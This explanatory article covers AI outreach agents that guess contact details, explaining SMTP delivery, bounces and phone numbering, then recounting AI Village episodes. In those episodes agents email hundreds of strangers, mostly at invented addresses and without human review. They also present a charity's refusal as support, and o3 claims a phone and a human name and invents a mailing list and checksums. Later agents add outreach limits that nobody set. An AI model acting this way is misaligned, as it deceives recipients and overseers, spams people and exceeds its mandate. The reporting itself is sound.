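# AI agents that guess email addresses, phone numbers and contact names when sending outreach

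## How an outreach agent fills in a recipient, and what a wrong one does

An outreach agent is an AI system that sends messages on its own to people who did not ask to hear from it, such as sales prospects, journalists or charities. It either receives a list of recipients or picks them itself. Most such agents use a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, connected to software for searching the web, reading files and sending mail. The agent needs contact details, such as an email address, a phone number or the name of the person to reach, and it often lacks one of them. A human assistant would usually look the detail up, ask for it, or report that it is missing. An agent can do the same, but some agents have guessed a plausible address and sent the message to it. The consequences range from a returned email to a call to a stranger, depending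 on how the agent came by the recipient and how mail and telephone networks handle a wrong one.

### From the request to the recipient field

Suppose a user types "write to the head of marketing at Harrow Tools and offer them our catalogue software" (the firm and its staff are made up). The user hasn't given the marketing head's name, the domain the firm uses for email, or the name of that person's mailbox. The agent searches the web and finds a team page that lists Dana Whitlock as marketing director. The page gives no address for her, but it does show one that starts with info@. This is a role address, which belongs to a function rather than a particular person.

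To send the message it has drafted, the model makes a tool call, a structured request to use software. The call has fields for the recipient, subject and body. Mail software typically rejects a call with an empty recipient field, but at most it checks that the text in the field is formatted like an address. If the agent has no address for Whitlock, it can stop and tell the user, write to info@, or put something else in the field.

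An outreach agent can fill in a recipient's address in five ways. It may use an address the user gave, look one up in a contact list such as the company's customer database, or read one from a published page. It may also guess the address from a pattern. If other people at Harrow Tools write from firstname.lastname addresses, dana.whitlock@harrowtools.example is a reasonable guess, though the agent has no evidence that the mailbox exists. Finally, the model may invent the address, and possibly the person too, with no basis in anything from the user, the files or the web.

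An address with a real source can still be wrong, for example because it is out of date. Leiding and Dähn (2016), in *Dead Letters to Alice*, tested the addresses that users of PGP, an encryption program, had attached to their public keys over some 25 years. Of 3,183,950 distinct and well-formed addresses, 892,142 (28.0%) had no mailbox, and another 12.9% failed because of their domains. A firm's own customer list should do better, because nobody had verified the PGP entries when users made them and some were very old. ZeroBounce, which sells address checking and so benefits when firms worry about old lists, estimates that at least 23% of an email list decays within 12 months.

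A program may also be unable to read what a human visitor sees on a published page. *Beyond "[at]"* (2026) measured how 17,712 computer science scholars show their email addresses on their homepages. The researchers' browser could not get into 8.8% of the pages. Among the pages that opened without an access challenge and had an address, only 51.4% gave it in plain form. Of the homepages the researchers could reach, 26.0% redirected elsewhere, and 36.1% of those redirects no longer led to a page about the scholar, which is roughly one reachable homepage in eleven. Addresses are probably harder to get from company staff pages, since scholars generally want strangers to be able to write to them.

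An ordinary tool call doesn't record where the address in its recipient field came from. An address the agent copied from a contact page and one the model made up are both correctly formatted strings, so the software sends to either.

### Why guessing comes easily to a language model

A language model writes a tool call much as it writes a sentence, a few characters at a time, favouring text that is likely to follow what came before. Work addresses are more regular than most text, so if the context includes "Dana Whitlock" and "Harrow Tools" when the model fills in the recipient field, her first name, a dot, her last name and the firm's domain are a very likely continuation. The field has no natural place to report that the address is missing, so the model would have to abandon the call and write something else. When the model has less to go on, it invents contacts in the same way, writing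 a plausible name and a plausible domain whether or not either exists.

The direct evidence for this account is old. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested whether models could reproduce real people's email addresses. When the researchers supplied the text that had preceded an address in the training data, the best model, GPT-Neo, got as many as 8.80% right, including some addresses that followed no standard pattern. Without that text, the models got very few right, and most of those followed a common pattern. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised many addresses but associated them poorly with their owners' names.

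*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined why a model produces one person's address and not another's when several people share a first name. Addresses that shared more fragments with text added in later training were more likely to appear, and a simple statistical model could predict much of the outcome from this overlap. So the address a model produces for one John may depend a good deal on text about other people.

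Both studies concern models that recall addresses from training, without a search tool. An agent that can search has less need to rely on recall, and models have changed a lot since 2022, so neither study is a guide to current error rates, which later tests have measured more directly. But the mechanism probably carries over. When a model has a name and a domain but no record of the actual address, the easiest thing to write is an address that follows the usual pattern.

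### What a mail server does with the address

In dana.whitlock@harrowtools.example, the part after the @ is the domain, and the part before it, the local part, names a mailbox there. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for passing mail between servers, allows only the host named in the domain to interpret the local part, so an outsider has no public rule for working it out. Harrow Tools may use dana.whitlock, dwhitlock or whitlock2, and may have switched from one to another when it changed mail systems. The standard also allows a server to treat "Smith" and "smith" as different users, but all 28 email providers covered by *One Email, Many Faces*, a study presented at a security conference in 2026, ignore capitals. Twelve of them also accept other variants of an address as the same mailbox.

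Delivery then goes through four steps.

1. The sending server looks up the domain's mail record (its "MX record"), a public entry that names the server responsible for the domain's mail.
2. It connects to that server and gives the sender's address.
3. It names the recipient. The receiving server replies with a code: 250 if it accepts the recipient, or 550, a permanent failure, if it has no such user. A 550 reply leads to a bounce, a notice to the sender that the message could not be delivered.
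4. It transmits the text. When the receiving server confirms that it has the whole message, it must either deliver the message or report that it failed to.

The codes come from the 2008 standard. Its revision, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), keeps most of the older text and describes the lookup in the first step and the handover of responsibility in the last. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, has approved the revision as an Internet Standard (IETF, *Protocol Action*).

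The mail record belongs to the domain, and the lookup in step 1 does not use the local part. Every address at harrowtools.example, real or made up, has the same valid mail record. A program that checks only the record will catch a misspelt or abandoned domain but will accept any mailbox name. In Leiding and Dähn's sample, 2,773,587 addresses were at domains with a mail record, and nearly a third of those addresses had no mailbox.

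Commercial data suggest a wider gap. In *Email Deliverability Benchmarks 2026*, Lebda (2026) drew on 10.2 million address checks and found that 12.3% of addresses were invalid, but only 0.3% of checks failed because the domain had no mail record. By his count, about 97% of the invalid addresses were at working domains. Lebda founded BounceZero, which sells mailbox checks, so he has a commercial interest in showing that domain checks miss nearly all invalid addresses. The share was lower in the academic sample, where Leiding and Dähn found that about two thirds of invalid addresses had failed at the mailbox and the rest at the domain. Old personal addresses lose their domains more often than business addresses do, which may explain much of the difference.

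The reply in step 3 comes before any text is sent, so a sender can ask whether the server would accept an address and then disconnect without sending a message. This is called a mailbox check. Leiding and Dähn ran such checks on 2.2 million addresses. Before trusting a server's replies, they asked it about a mailbox named with a long random string of letters and digits, which almost certainly did not exist. The FBI's server rejected the random name, so its replies were informative. The CIA's server accepted it. Domains like the CIA's, whose mail servers accept messages to any address whether or not the mailbox exists, are called accept-all domains. Operators set servers up this way to conceal which accounts are real, or to catch mail with a typing error in the name. A sender can't use a 250 reply from such a server to confirm a guessed address.

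Mailbox checks have other weaknesses, some of them by design. Some servers reject an unknown sender at first and accept it on a later attempt, so Leiding and Dähn had to try up to four times over six hours. The 2008 standard provides a separate command for verifying a mailbox, but lets operators switch it off. Klensin also considers it reasonable for a server to disconnect a sender that names a large number of recipients, most or all of them invalid, because spammers harvest addresses that way. An agent that tries every likely spelling of a name against one server, for a long list of people, starts to look like a harvester. Results also change over time. When Leiding and Dähn repeated the procedure on 31,840 of their addresses, 87.7% gave the same result. A positive result shows only that a mailbox exists, and its owner may have stopped reading it years ago.

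Estimates of how common accept-all, or "catch-all", domains are differ widely, and the companies that publish them sell address checking. ZeroBounce found that more than 9% of the addresses it checked in 2025 were catch-all. Lebda's benchmark put 33.1% of checks at catch-all domains. *The Catch-All Mirage*, a companion study (Lebda, 2026), found that 64.9% of those results came from two consumer providers, Yahoo and T-Online, whose servers do not disclose whether a mailbox exists. Where a server gave a definite answer, the study put true accept-all configuration at 1.4%. A sender gets no usable answer from either Yahoo or an accept-all firm, but for guesses at work addresses the 33.1% figure is far too high.

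### The four outcomes of a guess

A message sent to a guessed address has four possible outcomes. It may reach the right person, or it may bounce. The server may accept it without the sender learning what happened to it, as is the case at accept-all domains. Or it may reach a stranger, such as a namesake at the same firm or whoever has taken over a former employee's mailbox. Such a misdirected message can raise questions of privacy law.

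Of the four, only the bounce reliably produces a signal, and even that can come late. Klensin notes that some servers verify the recipient only after they have received the message text. Twilio, a company that sends email for other businesses, warns its customers that a bounce can arrive minutes or hours after the receiving system accepted the message, so one message may be counted as both delivered and bounced. A server may also forward a message to another address without telling the sender and return the ordinary 250 code. A 250 reply therefore shows only that the server accepted the message, even if the agent records it as "delivered". A reply from Whitlock herself would be much better evidence that the message reached her.

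A made-up example shows how much this hides. Suppose an agent guesses 100 addresses. Twenty are at accept-all domains, and none of them produces a late bounce. Of the other 80, 32 have a mailbox, but 4 of those mailboxes belong to the wrong person.

| | Formula | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed addresses | N | 100 |
| At accept-all domains | A | 20 |
| At other domains, mailbox exists | E | 32 |
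| Of those mailboxes, owned by someone else | W | 4 |
| Bounces the sender sees | N − A − E | 48 |
| Apparent deliveries | A + E | 52 |
| Known to have reached the right person | E − W | 28 |

The sender sees 48 bounces and 52 apparent deliveries. The full figures in the table show that at least 28 of the 52 are correct, but the sender doesn't have those figures and cannot tell the 28 from the other 24. Some of the 20 messages to accept-all domains may also have been delivered correctly, so the number of correct deliveries is between E − W and E − W + A. Here that is 28 to 48, or 54% to 92% of apparent deliveries.

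The bounce rate is also a poor measure of how well the agent guesses. If a is the share of guesses at accept-all domains and p is the share of the remaining guesses that hit an existing mailbox, the bounce rate is (1 − a)(1 − p). In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. If 60 of the 100 addresses had been at accept-all domains and the agent had guessed just as well at the other 40, the bounce rate would have halved to 24%. Messages that reach a stranger don't count as bounces, because the stranger's mailbox accepts mail like any other.

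### Bounces and the sender's reputation

A high bounce rate lowers the sender's reputation, a score that mail providers use to help decide whether later messages reach the inbox or the spam folder. Providers count bounces against senders because people who mail bought or harvested lists produce many of them.

As of September 2026, AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* advise customers of Amazon's bulk email service to keep their bounce rate below 2%. At 5% or more, AWS places the account under review, and at 10% or more it may pause sending from the account until the customer has fixed the problem. The rate includes only permanent failures, such as an address that does not exist, and excludes bounces from full mailboxes. AWS calculates it over what it calls a representative volume, an amount of mail typical of the customer, so the rate does not reset each week or month.

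With the figures from the example, an agent that sent only to guessed addresses would have a bounce rate of 48%, nearly five times the level at which AWS may stop its mail. Even if no other address on the list bounced, these guesses could make up only about one address in 24 before the whole list's bounce rate reached 2%, and about one in ten before it reached 5%. To stay under 2% on guesses alone, with a fifth of them at accept-all domains, the agent would have to guess an existing mailbox at the other domains more than 97.5% of the time.

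Even with correct addresses, outreach would go against one of AWS's recommendations for reducing bounces, which is to send only to recipients who explicitly asked for the email. Outreach by definition goes to people who did not ask for it.

### Why a wrong phone number is different

At an ordinary company, a wrongly guessed email address usually bounces, because nearly all possible mailbox names are unused. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, and a firm with a thousand mailboxes uses very few of them, so a misspelt name or wrong address pattern will match nothing in most cases. Guesses resemble real names, though, so they reach namesakes more often than random strings would. At a large free mail provider, where a huge number of people share one domain, an address made from a common first and last name probably belongs to somebody.

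Telephone numbers are short, and carriers hand them out in dense blocks. A US number has a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange code and four more digits. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, requires carriers to report twice a year how many of their numbers are in use. According to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), carriers had assigned 53.1% of all their numbers to end users at the end of 2024. The share was 79.7% for mobile carriers and 30.7% for internet telephony providers.

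Those percentages cover only the numbers that carriers hold. They are still a fair rough guide to made-up numbers if the model starts from a real area code and a familiar-looking exchange, as it probably will. Ten random digits would reach a subscriber less often, since many combinations lie in blocks that no carrier has received. If a model changes one of the last three digits of a mobile number, the new number has, on the national average, about a four in five chance of belonging to another subscriber. Among the made-up email guesses above, 52 at ordinary domains missed the intended person, and only 4 of those, about one in thirteen, reached someone else.

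Some assigned numbers do not ring a person's phone, because a business may hold many numbers for a few lines. An agent can also reach a stranger without guessing, by dialing a number from an old contact list. When a residential customer gives up a number, the carrier holds it back for 45 to 90 days and may then assign it to someone new.

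## AI Village, autumn 2025: about 300 emails to charities and game journalists

The fullest public account of agents emailing addresses they had made up comes from AI Village, an experiment in which language models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together. The US non-profit Sage has run it on weekdays since the start of April 2025 through its AI Digest project, and publishes a replay of what the agents do. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four of the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, inventing most of the addresses.

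### What the agents can do

Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a Google Workspace account with Gmail. Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, described the working cycle in *How the AI Village works* (2026). The model receives a prompt describing its situation, along with its own notes and the latest events. It replies by choosing a step, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. A server carries out the step, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt. To write an email, most agents open Gmail and type an address into the recipient box.

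After about 40 actions, the server encourages an agent to write notes, and the agent then starts afresh with only those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. An address that it made up on Monday could therefore appear in Tuesday's notes as fact.

The operators usually post a new goal in the agents' group chat each Monday and send perhaps one to four more messages during the week. In autumn 2025, the agents could send emails without human approval.

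### Two goals that led to email

Neither goal mentioned email. On 20 October 2025 Binksmith asked the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". They built a web tool that tells people which benefit programmes they may qualify for, and planned to advertise it on Reddit. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), Reddit blocked their network on 28 October, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, called for an immediate switch to emailing charities. By the end of that day the agents had emailed more than 50 organisations.

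The next goal, set on 3 November, was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents built a word-grouping game called Connections Daily and spent most of the first week getting it online. From 10 November they promoted it by email in what they called a "Chaotic Swarm". AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* puts this campaign at about 120 to 150 emails, sent to gaming media, schools, technology publications and the wellness programmes of hospitals and other health organisations.

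Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as one of the agents that sent the emails, wrote the summaries on both of these pages, and both carry a warning that the summary may contain inaccuracies. The figures below come from those summaries, except the last entry, which is calculated from them.

| | Poverty goal | Puzzle goal |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing began | 28 October | 10 November |
| Emails sent | 60–70 or more by 30 October | about 120–150 |
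| Bounces | 3 on the first day, "several more" on the second | 6 of 29 to technology and gaming contacts, 0 of 60 to health organisations |
| Response | a refusal from one charity, some automatic replies | about 11–14 visitors to the game |

### The operators' own account

The figure of 300 comes from a human author, Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on the Village. Her post *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, dated 21 November 2025, reported that four Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person. The post is about whether the agents tell the truth, so it deals mostly with the false claims inside the emails and gives the addresses one sentence.

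Only one charity answered: Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty. Two of its representatives replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the other agents that Heifer's reply was "social proof", and all four Claude models later cited Heifer as a supporter.

The summaries' totals add up to between 180 and 220 emails, short of 300. They probably undercount the poverty campaign's emails, which would explain part of the gap. In that campaign, the agents wrote to more than 50 organisations on the first day and more than 20 others on the second, and sent follow-ups, which would put the total above 70. Tekofsky's figure is also for emails the agents "attempted to send", and some of those may not have been sent.

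Other models in the Village sent far fewer. GPT-5 wrote seven emails, with the same kind of false endorsement as the Claude models' emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven that Tekofsky considered truthful, and OpenAI's o3 wrote none. Tekofsky doesn't report whether GPT-5 or Gemini invented any addresses, so the comparison reveals little about which models guess. Gemini's low number may not reflect restraint, because its email program froze on the first day of the poverty campaign and it spent the next two days trying to get back in.

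o3 sent nothing, so it gave no evidence about addresses either, but Tekofsky found a related habit. When o3 lacked a piece of data, it often made up a plausible placeholder and later treated it as real, far more than the other agents did. She suspects this happens because its notes get shortened. The agents had run into similar trouble that summer with a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people.

### What the figures leave open

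Tekofsky quantifies the addresses only as "the majority" and "a few dozen". She doesn't distinguish between addresses guessed from a pattern and those invented outright, which matters for judging the risk because a pattern guess is much more likely to reach somebody's mailbox. It's also unclear how many different recipients there were, since some of the 300 emails were repeat messages to the same organisations.

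She also doesn't explain how the operators determined that a message had reached a human. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60, then at least 240 of the 300 messages reached nobody. Perhaps 15 bounces appear in the summaries. Either many more bounces went unnoticed or unrecorded, or servers accepted many messages and delivered them to no one. Some messages may also have reached mailboxes whose owners never opened them, and an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

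The most serious gap concerns misdirected messages. Tekofsky counts messages that reached "any human recipient", which would include a stranger who owned the guessed address. There is no mention of a complaint from an unintended recipient, but most people who receive a stray pitch for a puzzle game would delete it.

Researchers could now fill in much of this. AI Digest has opened the Village's records, about 1.14 million steps of computer use with screenshots, to researchers who apply for access. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes each step an agent took in Gmail, so someone could trace every address to the page where the agent first saw it, or establish that the agent had never seen it. The dataset's documentation advises checking an agent's narration against the screenshots, because agents misreport what they did. It also warns that the AI-written summaries were generated without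 access to what happened inside the computer sessions, which is a reason to treat the table's numbers as rough. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to encourage such work. Even a full count would miss strangers who received a message and did not reply.

### How the agents read bounces and silence

According to the summaries, the agents found no substantive replies in their inboxes on 29 October, the day after the first wave. One day is too short to conclude much, since a charity may take a week to answer a stranger, and the first bounces had shown that some of the addresses were wrong. The agents responded by sending urgent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and by writing to more organisations. Follow-ups to addresses that didn't exist achieved nothing, and the rest were second unrequested emails within two days.

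In November the agents examined their bounced emails and drew a doubtful conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent 60 emails to health organisations at wellness@ addresses on their own domains. None bounced, and the agents recorded all 60 as delivered. Opus 4.1 had sent 29 emails to technology and gaming contacts, and 6 bounced. The agents paused to check their contacts and drew up an "Email Reliability Matrix", which rated specific role addresses such as wellness@ and tips@ as reliable and general ones such as contact@ and hello@ as unreliable.

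If both groups had the same chance of bouncing, all six bounces would fall among the 29 less than once in a thousand times, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. But the groups differed in more than the form of the address. A different agent was watching each inbox, and Haiku may have missed bounces that Opus noticed. Health organisations also run different mail systems from games websites, and some may have accept-all domains, which accept mail sent to any address. An agent that picks its recipients by their bounce rate will drift towards such domains. The summary doesn't mention Haiku finding the wellness@ addresses on the organisations' websites, and the uniform pattern suggests that it guessed at least some of them.

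Visits to the game provide a rough check. It had had about 25 visitors by the end of the campaign, and the agents attributed 45% to 57% of the traffic to their emails, or 11 to 14 people. They also claimed that 29% of the health emails led to a click, which would be about 17 clicks if it applied to all 60. That is slightly more than the 11 to 14 visitors, but one person may have clicked twice, some mail filters open links automatically, and the percentage may be based on fewer emails, since a fault in the web links had prevented the agents from tracking clicks until the last days. With those reservations, a dozen or so visitors fits Tekofsky's figure of a few dozen readers much better than it fits 60 confirmed deliveries.

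### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

Five weeks after Tekofsky's post, an email from an agent in the Village reached its intended recipient and caused more anger than any of the emails to invented addresses had. On 22 December 2025 the operators set the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces their message, which asked the agents to help a variety of people and to get confirmation that each act "is appreciated for it to count". Several agents chose to send thank-you emails. On the first day Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, sent 11.

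Opus 4.5 also found a good source of email addresses in GitHub commits, which are records of changes to a project's code. Each commit normally includes its author's address. GitHub doesn't show the address on the commit's page, but adding ".patch" to the page's URL brings up a plain-text version that includes it. On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 used this method on a commit to the Go programming language and found a working address for Rob Pike, one of the language's creators.

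In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reconstructed the next few minutes from the data behind the public replay. At 18:37 UTC, Opus 4.5 reported that it had the address. It needed several computer sessions to fill in the recipient, the subject and six paragraphs of praise, because the sessions kept ending before it had finished. At 18:43 it announced that the act of kindness was complete. In the half hour before, it had thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created well-known programming languages.

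The agent checked its work using a routine the agents called "Law M", which required them to see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and confirm that the number of messages in the Sent folder had gone up by one. This is a sensible precaution for agents that sometimes believe they have sent an email when they haven't. But it only confirms that a message was sent, and the operators had asked for confirmation that somebody was glad to get it. In the progress reports that Willison published, Opus 4.5 never discusses whether Pike would welcome the email.

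Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember being so angry, and attacked the AI industry for consuming so many resources while its machines thanked him for simpler software. Rich Hickey, the creator of the Clojure language, received a similar message from Haiku 4.5 and published a sarcastic reply, *Thanks AI!* Van Rossum replied "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness, including thanks to one another. AI Digest's summary records one warm reply, from a Canadian chair-caning business.

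The agent addressed the email correctly. The address came from a real source and belonged to Pike, and the message arrived. However, the source was a technical record, and Pike hadn't published his address there to invite messages.

### The dispute over the emails

Willison's article also preserves an earlier version of Tekofsky's post. The current text explains that the invented addresses kept most emails from reaching anyone, but that passage originally began, "Luckily their fanciful nature protects us as well". Willison replied that this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes and the fault lay in letting them send unsolicited email to real people with no human review. He thinks only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also objected to the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because he had seen comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had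 no part in running the experiment.

Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the operators hadn't properly considered the matter. He said the operators gave the agents email accounts to see how well the agents could manage real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time. But Pike's reaction was strong and other people's was more negative than the operators had expected, so they had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. He conceded that they should probably have done so during the poverty goal.

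The original remark was right that invented addresses cut the number of people who got a message, from as many as 300 to a few dozen. This was a weak safeguard because it lasted only while the agents were bad at finding addresses, and by Christmas one of them had a reliable method. The remark also left out strangers who might own a guessed address. Willison's objection applies equally to right and wrong addresses, and the Pike case supports it. Binksmith is probably also right that each email took its reader only seconds, but the people who complained objected mainly to getting such a message at all.

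The email industry has no settled view on whether the thank-you messages were spam. Andrew Bonar, co-founder of the trade publication emailexpert, compares two standards in his article there, *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, counts any unsolicited bulk email as spam, and the thank-you messages fit that definition. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, focuses on deception, such as lookalike domains. Bonar thinks the agents broke its guidance too, partly because he regards Law M as "simulated engagement". That seems a stretch, because an agent checking its own Sent folder deceives nobody. Like Willison, he concludes that email sent without a human decision is almost certainly spam.

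Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy and that the operators should disable the accounts. He changed his mind when he realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for a free email account elsewhere, so the operators would need the instruction anyway.

### Outreach since the instruction

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They quickly stopped, and began preparing contributions to other people's code as another way to be kind. Within the hour he had also ruled out unrequested code contributions and comments on GitHub, and they stopped those too. Over the rest of the day they wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and built a web form through which people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form and were still waiting when the day ended.

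The operators later replaced the flat ban with an approval system. By June 2026, agents had to submit the recipient and content through a "request outreach approval" tool before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. The operators approve a request if they expect the message to be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explained that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. Agents may still reply freely to people who write to them, and contact AI systems outside the Village. A later copy of these rules on the AI Village newsletter, from a time when the agents ran for eight hours a day instead of four, keeps the approval requirement.

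This gives the human review that Willison asked for, although the agents still have Gmail and the system relies on them to ask first. The review should catch unwelcome messages better than wrong addresses, because in Binksmith's description the agent doesn't have to state where it got an address, and a reviewer has little reason to doubt a plausible one such as wellness@. He gives no figures for how many requests the operators approve or how often an agent goes ahead without asking.

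Published accounts from 2026 describe the agents reaching the public in other ways. For a charity fundraiser in April, they made 29 campaign pages, a YouTube channel and two games. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that they raised $510 from 17 donors. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, promoted the fundraiser in a forum post and identified itself as an AI at the start. In June the operators set a goal very similar to the one that had led to the charity emails. The opening summary of AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) describes a first-aid website and doesn't mention an email campaign. These accounts are only summaries, so the agents may have sent a few emails that they omit.

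AI Digest's *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, from August 2026, reports that the newer agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models restrict their own outreach more tightly than their prompts require. One of them, Luna, had filled its notes with rules against messaging or bothering anyone, even though its assigned goal at the time was to reach out to other AI agents.

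## AI Village, summer 2025: the mailing list of 93 people that did not exist

In June 2025, the agents in AI Village spent four days looking for a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. OpenAI's o3 had made it up, and the other agents had copied it into their notes. People watching the experiment told the agents several times that the list did not exist.

The agents had set out to write an interactive science-fiction story, "Resonance", and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They started in mid-May and worked two hours each weekday. Visitors could still write to them in the group chat then. The agents were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, which joined a few days into the project.

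### The invented budget and the invented phone

o3 took charge of finding a venue. Just before the project began, it proposed paying with "the shared Agent Village credit card", and Binksmith told the agents that they had no such card, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 also made up a budget. The agents were still relying on it when a venue quoted Sonnet 3.7 a price of $7,500. In 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Sonnet 3.7 sent three and Opus 4 sent four.

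When a public library in Oakland didn't answer, Opus 4 concluded that someone would have to phone the library. The agents couldn't speak or listen on a call. Opus 4 recognised this, and Sonnet 3.7 emailed the operators to ask them to call instead. o3 told the others it would handle the calls, and Tekofsky writes that it insisted it had a phone the whole team could rely on. A visitor offered to make the call, then pointed out that the agents could book the room online.

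o3 went on claiming to have a phone. Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story aloud at the event, had asked the agents by email whether they could talk on a call. As Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, recalls, o3 kept insisting that it could call her, and at one point said that it had a cell phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao. She didn't believe it. Someone who did might have waited for a call that could never come.

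### The search for the list

On 10 June Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a public park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet 3.7 made a sign-up form and began advertising on Twitter. o3 then said it had a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni slack" (a private group on the chat service Slack), neither of which existed. It told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

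All four agents then searched for the contacts. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) describes hours of searching in Google Drive, during which o3 reported checksums for files that weren't there. Several visitors told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking. Eventually Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" it by collecting the addresses in its own mailbox, which produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet 3.7 did much the same and added three contacts at venues, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets.

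On 13 June Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that they were wrong. He thought one of them had hallucinated the item and all of them had then recorded it. His message was about lost responses to the sign-up form, so the story had apparently changed by then from a mailing list to missing sign-ups.

AI Digest's machine-written summary lists the episode under 3 June, which would make it nine working days long. The recap puts the invention of the list after the venue search ended. The recap is probably right, because four working days from 10 June end on the day of Binksmith's message. At two hours a day, the episode took about eight of the 48 hours that the agents spent on the whole project.

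Meanwhile, real people had been signing up. On 16 June, two days before the event, Opus 4 opened the form and found eight responses. It emailed two of these people asking for help at the event, and both said yes. The event drew 23 people.

### How an invented item turns into a record

The operators' account of how an invention survives in the agents' notes has five steps.

1. An agent needs a fact it can't find and makes up a plausible one to keep working.
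2. It writes the made-up fact in its notes, perhaps with a remark that it is a placeholder.
3. The agent shortens its notes. The fact stays and the remark goes.
4. In the next session, the agent finds the fact in its notes with nothing to mark it as invented, and acts on it.
5. It mentions the fact in the group chat, and the other agents write it in their own notes.

Dropping a few words from a note can make a placeholder look like a real mailing list. In a made-up example, the first version of the note might read "no mailing list yet, assume 93 people as a placeholder", the second "mailing list: 93 people (placeholder)", and the third "mailing list: 93 people". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, except that the third no longer shows that the list isn't real.

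After the fifth step, four sets of notes match, but all of them are based on one message from o3. An agent that checks with its colleagues will get the same answer from each. The agents then record their search in the notes, so the longer they look for the list, the more entries mention it.

Christine Kozobarich, a writer who followed the agents from outside, saw the same loss of doubt in 2026. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by looking back at the log of its actions, but once that record has been shortened several times, only the conclusion is left.

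### The file name and the checksums

The file that Sonnet 3.7 created was empty, but its name suggested that it contained a list. "Export" implies that someone had copied the list out of another system, and "93" looks like a count. An agent that opened the file could conclude that the list had never existed or that someone had lost its contents. The name made the second conclusion seem more likely, and an agent whose notes no longer recorded who had made the file had little reason to prefer the first.

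The checksums o3 reported were SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any file into a number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Identical files give the same hash, so people use it to confirm that a copy matches the original. Without the file, the other agents had nothing to compare o3's hashes with, and a made-up hash looks just like a real one. People normally calculate a checksum from a file they have, so quoting one implies that the file exists.

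The hashes also matched o3's usual style. AI Digest's *o3* describes chat messages full of exact timestamps and code identifiers, and later that year o3 attached SHA-256 checksums to its work on the poverty project. To the other agents, a hash for a missing file would have looked like any other report from o3. Every empty file has the same SHA-256 hash, so a researcher with the logs could check whether o3 had run the procedure on Sonnet 3.7's empty file or made the hashes up.

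### How well the evidence supports this account

The operators could watch most of the episode directly, including o3's message, the empty file, the searches, the visitors' corrections and the rebuilt lists. These establish that o3 introduced the list and that the others acted on it, but not that the list began as a placeholder. The recap gives no reason for the invention, and Binksmith presented his explanation as something he thought had happened.

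Tekofsky proposed the placeholder explanation five months later, using other examples. In one, o3 started with an empty memory, got stuck creating a Twitter account, and suggested a made-up name and password. In another, it invented a person called Alex Doe for a personal website it had to build. She published no counts to back her comparison of o3 with the other models. While she was writing, o3 made up data again, and its notes described the new data as "synthetic". This is good evidence for the first two steps of her explanation, but it doesn't show o3 losing the label.

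o3 didn't need long notes to make things up. Futurism, a technology news site, reported on tests in which Transluce, a non-profit research company, found o3 claiming that it did its calculations on an external MacBook Pro. Transluce tested the model separately from the Village. The loss of labels is therefore a better explanation of why the list lasted than of why o3 invented it. In the case of the credit card, the agents switched to crowdfunding as soon as Binksmith corrected them.

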